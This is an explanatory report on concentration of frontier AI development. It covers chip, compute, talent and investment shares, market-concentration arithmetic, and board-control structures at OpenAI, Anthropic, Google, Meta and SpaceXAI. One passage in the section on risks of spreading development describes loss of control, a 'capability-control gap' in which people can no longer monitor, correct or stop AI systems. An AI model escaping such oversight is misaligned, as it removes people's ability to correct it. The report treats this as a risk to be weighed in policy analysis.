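# Does diversifying ownership and control of frontier AI development reduce concentration risk?

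## What would be diversified, and which risks is that meant to reduce?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write text and software, interpret images and carry out long tasks on a computer. A few companies in the United States and China build them. Politicians, researchers and some of the companies' own executives have proposed sharing this work, or its profits and the decisions about it, more widely. Some want the public to own shares in the companies. Others want more organisations to be able to build frontier models, or more countries to have a say in governing them. People often describe all these proposals as ways to "democratise" AI, but they change different things and address different dangers.

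### What it takes to build a frontier model

A developer is any organisation that trains frontier models, whether a company, a state or a partnership. It needs compute (the computing capacity to train and run models), skilled people, data and money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers use these inputs. In pre-training, the developer feeds a model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and whoever holds them can run and alter the model. Post-training then refines the model for use, which takes less compute and a great deal of human labour.

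Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy research institute, put the cost at hundreds of millions to billions and counted five to ten firms in the United States that produce such systems. Some developers train on their own chips, while others rent capacity from a computing provider, which gives the provider power over them.

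### Ownership, control and representation

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four aims that people call "democratisation": wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, wider sharing of its profits, and wider participation in governing it. These aims sometimes conflict. For instance, if a developer publishes a model's weights, many more people can use and adapt the model, but nobody can recall it if it proves dangerous. Proposals to diversify frontier AI development are easier to compare if we identify whether each one changes ownership, control or representation.

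Ownership is a legal claim on a developer's profits and assets, with or without votes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has shareholders of both kinds. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, describes a Class N share with the same economic rights as the ordinary Class A share but no vote, except where the law requires one. The holders are mainly business partners, and *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names Amazon and Google among them. In June 2026, Nolan (2026) valued Google's stake at roughly $135 billion. Google can therefore profit from Anthropic without a vote on who sits on its board. The filing also describes a single Class F share, held by a company belonging to Anthropic's seven co-founders, which has no claim on profits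 but carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders.

Control is the power to decide or block what a developer trains, releases or withholds. A government can have it without owning any of the developer. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the country. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all its customers to be sure of complying. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected that this order had not come through a transparent statutory process. Access returned about two weeks later (Fortune, 2026).

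The European Commission has a comparable power under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, which lets it request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The power has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers companies wherever they are headquartered, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

Representation means having a recognised voice in decisions, though not necessarily a vote or veto. Bengio and colleagues wrote the *International AI Safety Report* with help from an Expert Advisory Panel, whose members were nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. The panel "provided technical feedback only", and the writers kept full discretion over the text. A Kenyan nominee can get an error corrected or a neglected risk discussed if the writers agree. The report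 recommends no policies, so panel members have at most an indirect influence on what a developer trains or releases.

Independence is harder to observe than any of these. It is the degree to which a developer can act, refuse or expose wrongdoing without another party's permission. Two developers with entirely different shareholders may have little independence if both rent their chips from the same supplier.

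### Five kinds of concentration risk

Concentration risk is harm that becomes more likely because only a few actors control frontier AI development. The most familiar kind is market power, the ability of a few firms to set prices and terms and keep rivals out. For example, a cloud company that sells its own models could charge competing developers more for the chips they need. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the large technology firms, argues in *Tackle Corporate Concentration Across the Entire AI Stack* that those firms have used their data and money to control key inputs at every level of the supply chain.

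Dependence means that people, companies or countries rely on a model that someone else can take away. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers outside the United States lost access to Fable 5 because of a decision by a government they had not elected. Poorer countries have fewer alternatives when this happens. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, called the global south "incredibly vulnerable" to the centralisation of AI resources in the north.

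Shared failure is the risk that a single fault can disrupt many institutions at once because they use the same few models. A hospital, a bank and an electricity company that run on one model, for example, could all go wrong on the same day. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, compares concentrated AI models with the largest banks, whose activities the state regulates at source because their collapse would spread. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds that failures can also become correlated through shared infrastructure and decision procedures.

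Seizure of power means that a small group uses frontier AI to take or keep power without effective checks. A ruler might, for example, replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey unlawful orders those people would have refused. Companies and governments may also seize power together. Another participant in the expert study imagined the three largest private AI corporations collecting a critical mass of data and selling it to a government, which then uses it for surveillance.

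The last kind of risk, the narrowing of values, can occur without anyone breaking a law. If three developers train their models to give the same answer to a contested moral question, people from other traditions will get that answer wherever they ask. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes five companies as controlling the models that increasingly mediate human experience. In an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar of the research institute Forethought argues that once AI systems are used throughout the economy, government and the military, the goals their makers gave them will shape the future more than anything else, and that a few people may have chosen those goals.

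A remedy for one of these risks may do nothing for another. For example, a public fund that pays every citizen a dividend from AI profits would share some of the gains from market power, but hospitals and banks would still use the same models.

### What can get worse when development spreads

Racing, which means cutting time or care on safety to stay ahead of a rival, is one of three dangers that may grow as the number of developers increases. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global policy centre, the policy researcher Miles Brundage warns that rapid development is already driving such corner-cutting, and that catastrophic accidents, misuse or violent conflict could follow. How much each additional competitor adds to the pressure is disputed.

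Proliferation is the spread of dangerous capabilities to actors who would misuse them. Distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", can speed this spread even when the teacher's weights stay secret. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who obtained highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself push the frontier forward. Capabilities can also spread through theft, and every additional developer has weights to guard. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (AGI is artificial general intelligence) calls the implications of a single project for information security unclear, because it would have fewer systems to protect but not necessarily fewer security components, and it might provoke larger attacks sooner.

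Another risk is loss of control over an AI system itself, in which people can no longer correct or stop it. (Elsewhere, "control" refers to power over a developer.) With more developers, more teams would run training experiments, and the care taken by most of them may not make up for one team's carelessness. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a "capability-control gap" between what AI systems can do and the ability of developers, governments and other institutions to monitor and interrupt them. They don't quantify the gap because there is no agreed measure of either the capabilities or the ability to supervise them. If the supervisors are already struggling, having more developers to supervise could widen the gap. But several competent developers might also examine one another's systems and find faults that a single developer would miss, so diversification could raise or lower this risk.

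### The argument for diversification

The case for spreading frontier development, in whichever form, rests on three premises:

1. A few companies and states control frontier AI development.
2. This concentration makes the harms of market power, dependence, shared failure, seizure of power or narrowing of values likelier.
3. The proposed measure creates decision-makers who are independent in fact.

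If all of them hold, the measure reduces at least one concentration risk. One still has to weigh that gain against any increase in racing, proliferation or loss of control that the measure causes.

Few people dispute that frontier AI development is concentrated. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), describes a small number of corporations and countries as holding most of the compute, talent and datasets that frontier development requires. Counts of frontier companies vary, from five in *The AI Risk Spectrum* to the Carnegie Endowment's five to ten in the United States alone, probably because it is unclear exactly which companies are at the frontier.

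The causal premise needs a separate defence for each harm, and the evidence is stronger for some harms than for others. The June suspension is a recorded instance of dependence, whereas *From Turing to Tomorrow* treats catastrophic single points of failure as a "more speculative" reason for regulation. Some harms might also persist after concentration ends, because ten developers who use similar data and methods could all build in the same flaw. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that, in arguments for catastrophe, evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole path.

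Independence receives the least scrutiny, most likely because the other quantities are easy to count. Shareholders, companies and panel seats appear in public documents, but independence can be observed only when a developer refuses something that a more powerful party wants, which happens rarely and often in private. Experience of ordinary markets, where a second bakery is a real alternative to the first because it doesn't need the first one's permission to bake, probably also encourages people to assume that separate AI developers are independent.

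Frontier AI fits that picture badly. Google's frontier models compete with Anthropic's, yet in April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion more to Anthropic, $10 billion of it immediately and the rest if Anthropic meets certain milestones. Nolan also lists commitments of $5 billion from Microsoft and $10 billion from the chip maker Nvidia. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) treats such ties as part of the industry's circular financing, in which an investor's money can come back to it as payment for chips or cloud computing. *It’s Not Too Late to Stop the Monopolization of AI*, an article by competition campaigners, calls the apparent competition "largely an illusion".

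The investments alone don't seem to support so strong a conclusion. They give one company a way it could press another, but showing that anyone has used it would take further evidence. The form of the investment also matters. A $30 billion commitment that depends on milestones may give an investor more leverage than any number of non-voting shares. Pressure can also come from governments. Five American developers with different owners would all still be subject to the same export-control orders.

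### The main proposals

Public ownership has backers on both the left and the right of American politics. *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported interest from President Donald Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested giving 5% of the leading companies' equity to US sovereign funds. In a survey described in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026), 69% of respondents supported transferring half of the companies' stock to a public wealth fund.

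Other proposals address who has the capacity to build frontier AI. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) calls for an open research commons with enough resources to compete, and participants in the ITU's discussions suggested international compute facilities. Two other designs would pool development. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, and concedes that it would reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one. Merging frontier development into a single project is centralisation, even if more governments back it. In its series on an international AGI project, Forethought considers a coalition with formal membership and voting rules, modelled on Intelsat, the satellite consortium that governments founded in the 1960s.

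| Proposal | Ownership | Control | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of shares to the public, on Anthropic's terms | Wider | Stays with the founders and a trust | No real change |
| 5% of equity to US public funds (Moon) | Wider | Little change, even if the shares carry votes | No change |
| 50% of stock to a public wealth fund (Stanciuc) | Much wider | Could move to the fund's managers, if the shares carry votes | Depends on who appoints the managers |
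| Action against concentration in the supply chain (AI Now Institute) | Changes only if firms must sell assets | Weakens the hold of dominant suppliers | No change |
| Research commons or shared compute (Konwinski; ITU) | Existing developers unchanged | Wider, if the resources suffice for frontier work | Depends on who governs the facility |
| Power to withdraw a model, as in the EU | No change | Adds a party that can block | No change |
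| US-led allied partnership (*Domestic frontier AI regulation*) | Part public | Fewer separate decision-makers | Possible for allies |
| International project on the Intelsat model (Forethought) | Shared among members | Shared according to voting rules | Wider, for members |
| Seats on advisory bodies | No change | No change | Wider |

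## How concentrated are compute, talent and money at the frontier?

Concentration varies by input. One manufacturer makes nearly all the leading chips, whereas five American developers have broadly similar amounts of compute. A sixth developer would make the market for models less concentrated but would probably still need chips from the same manufacturer.

### Who makes the chips

Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips and pay a specialised manufacturer, called a foundry, to make them. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, including those of Nvidia and its competitor AMD. Part of TSMC's expansion into the United States began operating in 2025, which spreads production across two countries but keeps it under the same company.

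The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly. Its leading makers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. According to *Data Insights*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins memory and processor in one unit) were the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025, rather than the processors themselves.

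Chip design is less concentrated than manufacturing. Nvidia's designs provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest, and Huawei has a small but growing share. A developer that switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's therefore depends less on Nvidia, but almost as much on TSMC as before.

### Who owns the compute

The largest owners of data centres, or hyperscalers, are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that these five held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned about a quarter and Meta about a tenth, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

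Epoch calculates these shares by adding up the chips that each company has acquired from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, and converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic. One of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. Performance on real workloads also depends on memory and on the connections between chips, so two fleets with the same total may not be equally useful.

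Companies rarely publish their chip purchases in full, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies on company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It assigns a significant minority of chips to unnamed "other" customers. It also attributes chips to the technology company that runs them, even when outside investors own part of the data centre. The 71% is therefore better evidence of who controls the chips than of who paid for them.

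### Who uses it

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use to train and run their models. The table gives estimates for December 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), with each developer's share of the five-company total. SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's AI company, formerly called xAI and now part of SpaceX.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five | Whose chips |
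|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% | Mostly Google's |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% | Mostly Meta's |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% | Mostly its own |

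The figure for OpenAI is among the firmer ones because the company disclosed its data centres' electrical power, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Google and Meta don't disclose how they divide their chips among frontier models, advertising systems and (in Google's case) cloud customers, so their ranges are wide. DeepMind may have had anywhere from just over half as much compute as OpenAI to more than OpenAI.

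The estimates also omit the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. OpenAI doesn't direct those chips, but counting them might add around 25% to its total. The estimates exclude Chinese developers altogether. *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that Epoch AI started with American companies because its researchers know the American industry better.

Some of these suppliers are also competitors. Anthropic rents chips from Google, and in 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of its successor for up to $15 billion a year. xAI had built Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, for its own models. How much leverage such a supplier has depends on how long the contract runs and how it can be ended, which the estimates of compute don't cover.

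Together, the five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's share was around 10–15%. The exact share depends on how long chips take to install. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but only about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. Much of the compute that the five didn't use probably ran smaller developers' models, open-weight models (whose weights anyone may download), and the systems that choose advertisements and posts on social media.

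Enough chips physically exist to support more frontier developers. A government or company that wanted to create one could outbid existing users for the chips, though it would usually have to rent them from a hyperscaler.

### Which countries have it

In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI computing performance and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that Europe has roughly 5%, down from the 6–7% that analysts reported for early 2025. The American and Chinese shares come from a database of large clusters that Epoch AI has since retired. The database covered only 10–20% of world capacity, but Epoch AI considered it broadly representative. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat Epoch's Chinese figures as a lower bound because little information about China's computing infrastructure is public.

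Epoch AI has since tried another method, which uses customs records to trace where chips end up. As of October 2026, its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, adds that the American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are slower models.

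Smuggling makes China's share harder to estimate. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Domestic production seems unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

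Counting data centres gives a very different ranking, because a small server hall counts as much as a campus with hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Stanford HAI lists 5,427 data centres in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in the United Kingdom and 449 in China. The ITU cites a more relevant count by Oxford researchers, who found that only 32 countries host the kind of data centre needed for advanced AI development. A data centre's location also doesn't determine who controls it, since American hyperscalers own many facilities abroad and Chinese companies can rent capacity outside China.

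### Putting a number on concentration

Economists often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and *n* companies of equal size score 10,000/*n*. Squaring gives large companies extra weight, so a market split 80–20 scores 6,800, compared with 5,000 for one split 50–50. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, which is easier to picture.

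For the five developers' median compute, the sum is

28.45² + 25.84² + 19.42² + 16.26² + 10.04² ≈ 2,220,

equivalent to about 4.5 equal companies. Five companies cannot score below 2,000, so these five are close to an even split. The estimates are uncertain, but this affects the result less than one might expect. If DeepMind's compute were at the top of its range and the others' at their medians, the index would rise only to about 2,450.

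For countries, the 2025 shares of the United States, China and Europe alone give

75² + 15² + 5² = 5,875,

or about 1.7 equal countries. The newer customs estimates give almost 5,300 from the United States and China alone. In chip manufacturing, where TSMC has nearly the whole market for leading AI chips, the index must be close to 10,000. The same industry is thus moderately concentrated if one counts developers and extremely concentrated if one counts countries or foundries.

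The index also depends on how we define the market. We get 2,220 by treating the five developers as the whole market. If we instead measure them against all 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running at the time, they contribute only about 325 points. That seems far too low for the frontier, because chips that rank Instagram posts don't compete with OpenAI's models. But 2,220 is probably somewhat too high for the world as a whole, since it leaves out every Chinese developer.

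The index treats every company as independent, which is a more serious problem for assessing diversification. Google supplies Anthropic with chips and capital. Counting DeepMind and Anthropic as one decision-maker would raise the index by twice the product of their shares, about 1,000 points, to roughly 3,220. That increase is the most this one relationship could add, because it assumes complete dependence.

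Suppose a government sponsors a sixth developer and rents a million H100-equivalents for it from Amazon. The index for the developers falls from 2,220 to about 1,840, but the hyperscalers still own 71% of the world's compute.

### Talent and models

No public dataset counts the people who can run a frontier training project. The closest substitute in the AI Index is a count of "top AI authors and inventors", whom the data company Zeki identifies through their research, datasets and models. In 2025 Zeki counted 220,520 in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. Its data exclude China, so they cannot be used to compare the two leading countries. Switzerland and Singapore have the highest rates, at about 110 per 100,000 inhabitants each.

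Net migration of AI researchers and developers to the United States (arrivals minus departures) has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). Some of the fall could come from more people leaving. The net flow was still positive in 2025, so the United States is still adding to the largest pool of AI talent outside China, but much more slowly. Its position could last for years even if the flow stopped.

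Data on where researchers come from suggest that the American lead depends partly on immigration. TIME reports that the think tank MacroPolo analyzed authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found that China produces far more top AI researchers than the United States. Many go on to work in America. But a Stanford study of the team behind R1, the model that brought the Chinese developer DeepSeek worldwide attention in early 2025, found that more than half had never left China to study or work. At least in China, a lack of such talent seems to constrain new developers less than a lack of chips.

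The AI Index's current web page lists 59 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 35 from China, while the PDF edition lists 50 and 30. Epoch selects these models for their performance, historical importance or citations. The counts differ because Epoch keeps adding older models to its database, and the PDF uses a snapshot from February 2026. In both versions, the United States has about 1.7 times as many models as China.

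In the PDF edition, OpenAI released 19 of the 95 notable models, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. Industry produced 87 of the models, and universities working alone produced one. These counts are a weak measure of power at the frontier, because "notable" is a broader category than "frontier" and a company that releases five small models scores higher than one that releases a single leading model.

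### Money

Private investment is even more concentrated by country than compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports in its economy chapter that private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States, $12.4 billion in China and $5.9 billion in the United Kingdom. The United States received 83% of the world total, enough by itself to give a Herfindahl–Hirschman index of almost 6,900. California received $218 billion, several times the total for all countries outside the United States. The money also went to relatively few companies. Of 5,505 investments, 28 exceeded $1 billion, and OpenAI's $40 billion funding round alone equalled about 12% of the year's total.

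The comparison with China covers only private investment, so it is misleading as a measure of all AI spending. It excludes China's government guidance funds, which are state-initiated investment funds that put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. It also excludes large companies' spending from their own revenue. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. On these figures, the American lead is still very large, but much smaller than the 23 to 1 ratio in private investment.

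### Why the frontier concentrates

Training a frontier model is a fixed cost, which the developer pays upfront and which doesn't grow with the number of users. If training costs *F* and serving each of *N* users costs *v*, the average cost per user is *F/N + v*. For example, if training costs $1 billion and serving costs $10 per user per year, a developer with 10 million users needs $110 from each to break even in the first year, while one with 500 million needs $12. The smaller developer has to charge more, lose money or find customers who want something its larger rival doesn't offer.

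High fixed costs explain why there are few frontier developers better than they explain why there should be only one. In the example, growing from 500 million users to a billion lowers the average cost by only one dollar. Serving users also costs more than it does for ordinary software, because every answer takes computation. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half its compute for research and training and half for serving its products. A market with high fixed costs and substantial running costs can support several large companies.

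The fixed cost is also larger than the price of the final training run. Epoch estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research. This favours the largest developers, who can afford more failed experiments, but it may also help followers, who can skip approaches that others have shown don't work. Models soon become outdated, so the leader has to pay for the next one too.

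Chip shortages add to the advantage of size. When memory or packaging limits supply, companies that can commit billions of dollars in advance are best placed to secure chips. Epoch reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of using an AI chip had risen by about 30% that year, and considered purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. A smaller developer then pays more for the same experiment, even if nobody intends to exclude it.

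Revenue then pays for more compute. Anthropic's annualised revenue (its current rate of sales projected over a year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its quarterly spending on compute was set to rise from about $3 billion to $6 billion. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the previous year's amount. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they depend more on investors, the state or their other businesses.

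Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In what it calls a "naïve illustration", the two companies start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share would then grow by a third each year, reaching 40% in about two and a half years and 80% within five.

I would not treat this as a prediction. Annual spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion in 2026, and Epoch doubts that the leading developers' compute can keep quadrupling unless AI greatly accelerates economic growth. Their growth could slow well before they reach 80%. But the illustration does show that the spare capacity a new developer would rely on may not last. A public project that takes five years to arrange could face a much tighter market than one that starts now.

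### Evidence against a settled monopoly

Lynch (2026) writes in *Inside the AI Index* that American and Chinese models have traded places at the top of performance rankings several times since early 2025. DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, and in March 2026 Anthropic's best model led by 2.7%. Anthropic held that lead even though it had ended 2025 with about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute. More compute evidently doesn't guarantee the best model, at least when the gap in compute is no larger than that.

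Brookings, however, judges that the top Chinese models trail the American ones by several months or more, with the United States clearly ahead across a wide range of tests. This could be consistent with the 2.7% gap in scores, which does not directly measure the gap in capability. A few months' progress may move a particular score by only a few points.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report, finds that Chinese models are near the frontier and already widely used across the American economy, but attributes much of their apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. The committee wants the United States to build alternatives, so it has some reason to stress this explanation. If the explanation is broadly correct, Chinese developers can compete with American ones for customers, which limits market power, but the close scores overstate how many developers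 could advance the frontier on their own.

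## Does spreading shares in AI companies spread control over them?

Shares are easier to spread than chips or researchers. In November 2026 Anthropic sold about $81 billion in shares to the public, and a bill in the US Senate would transfer half the stock of large AI companies to a public fund. Both measures add owners, but whether they add anyone to the small group that decides what these companies train and release depends on the shares' voting rights and on who chooses the directors.

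### How a minority can outvote everyone else

In the simplest kind of company, every share has one vote. The shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. A founder with 15% of the shares has 15% of the votes. Many technology companies instead have a dual-class structure, in which the founders' shares carry extra votes. If a founder owns a fraction *s* of the shares with *k* votes each, and every other share has one vote, the founder's part of the total vote is

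*ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*).

A founder who owns 15% of the shares at ten votes each, when all other shares carry one vote each, has 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.85), or about 64%, of the votes. The owners of the other 85% would lose even if they all voted together, no matter how many of them there were.

A founder whose shares carry ten votes each, when all other shares carry one, needs more than one-eleventh of the shares, about 9.1%, to keep a majority of the votes. If this company doubled its share count by selling one-vote shares, the founder's stake would fall from 15% to 7.5% and their portion of the votes from 64% to 45%. Founders can also fall below the threshold by giving shares away.

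Anthropic's seven co-founders hold a Class F share that has 50.1% of the general vote however many other shares exist. They also own about 240 million ordinary shares each, together roughly 10% of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If they instead had ten-vote shares and everyone else had one vote per share, those gifts would leave them with about 17% of the votes. With the Class F share they keep their majority, and Lichtenberg points out that they would keep it even after giving away 98% of their stock.

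Investors used to resist unequal voting rights more successfully. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Dual-class technology companies also beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while single-class ones trailed by 2.4 points. These returns suggest that investors will keep accepting shares with weak votes or none. They don't show that founder control improves performance, since the most sought-after companies can most easily insist on it.

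### Who chooses the directors

At the five American developers compared in the previous section, outside shareholders cannot elect a majority of the board against the wishes of the people or bodies in this table.

| Developer | Who can elect the board | Their claim on profits | Who decides on a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, appoints every director | 26% | The chief executive, though the foundation's safety committee can halt it |
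| Anthropic | A trust elects four of seven directors, the founders' Class F share the other three | None from the trust's share or the Class F share | The chief executive and a responsible scaling officer, with board and trust approval in one case |
| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half of the votes at its parent, Alphabet | A small minority | Management, under that board |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% of the votes | About 13% | Management, under that board |
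| SpaceXAI | Elon Musk, with a majority of the votes at its parent, SpaceX | Less than half | Management, under that board |

The figures for Alphabet and Meta come from their 2025 proxy statements, which American companies send to shareholders before a vote. SpaceX reported its ownership to the US communications regulator before it absorbed xAI, so Musk's exact share will have changed since. At all three companies, the founders get their power from ordinary dual-class stock, and no outside body has a reserved right to appoint directors.

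OpenAI separates ownership from control in a different way. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft received about 27% of the equity, slightly more than the OpenAI Foundation, but only the foundation appoints directors. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, describes an agreement with California's attorney general under which the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The weakness of this power is that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Partly to address that worry, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board.

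OpenAI's board has used its strongest formal power, dismissing the chief executive, only once. It removed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, but employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he returned four days later, while most of the directors who had removed him left. The episode shows that people with no right to elect a director can defeat a board if the company cannot run without their work or money. We can't infer from it how a board would fare if it stopped a dangerous model, because an independent review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust rather than a dispute about safety.

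Anthropic's counterpart to the foundation is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its five trustees have no financial interest in the company, and one seat was vacant when Anthropic filed its prospectus. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust could elect only some of the directors in 2023, and the number was to rise over time. It now elects four of the seven. The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, called this "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and noted that the founders had helped to select the first trustees.

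The trust's choice of directors is also subject to a check. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's candidate for one designated seat and put the decision to a vote of employees. Employees receive a special class of stock for limited votes of this kind, and the co-founders cannot hold it. Stock exchanges normally expect independent directors to run a nominating committee, but Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. A founder therefore helps decide whether to challenge one of the trust's four choices.

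Accounts differ on whether the trust can stop a model. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can stop company decisions. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that under Anthropic's filing the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Both accounts can be partly right. According to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust must both approve the assessment if the case for proceeding relies heavily on other companies' models already posing similar risks. In every other case, the trust's main recourse is to replace directors, which could take longer than a release.

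### What Anthropic's new shareholders received

Anthropic's share sale is a useful test because it brought in many owners at once. Buyers on the market received Class A stock with one vote per share, but Anthropic warned in its filing that these holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that shareholders vote on. Class A shares together have 49.9% of the general vote, against the founders' 50.1%. An index of voting power, which measures how often a voter can change a result, would give Class A holders zero as long as the founders agree with one another.

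Outside investors as a group had slightly more control before the sale. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a board on which holders of voting preferred stock elected one director, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. The founders' share now decides that seat and the two that common shareholders used to fill. The sale therefore spread ownership but concentrated control, at least over the three seats that the trust doesn't fill.

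The new votes could matter in two situations. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the public's majority decides. The share also disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it. Ordinary shareholders could then elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose, but they couldn't replace all of those directors quickly, because the board would divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms.

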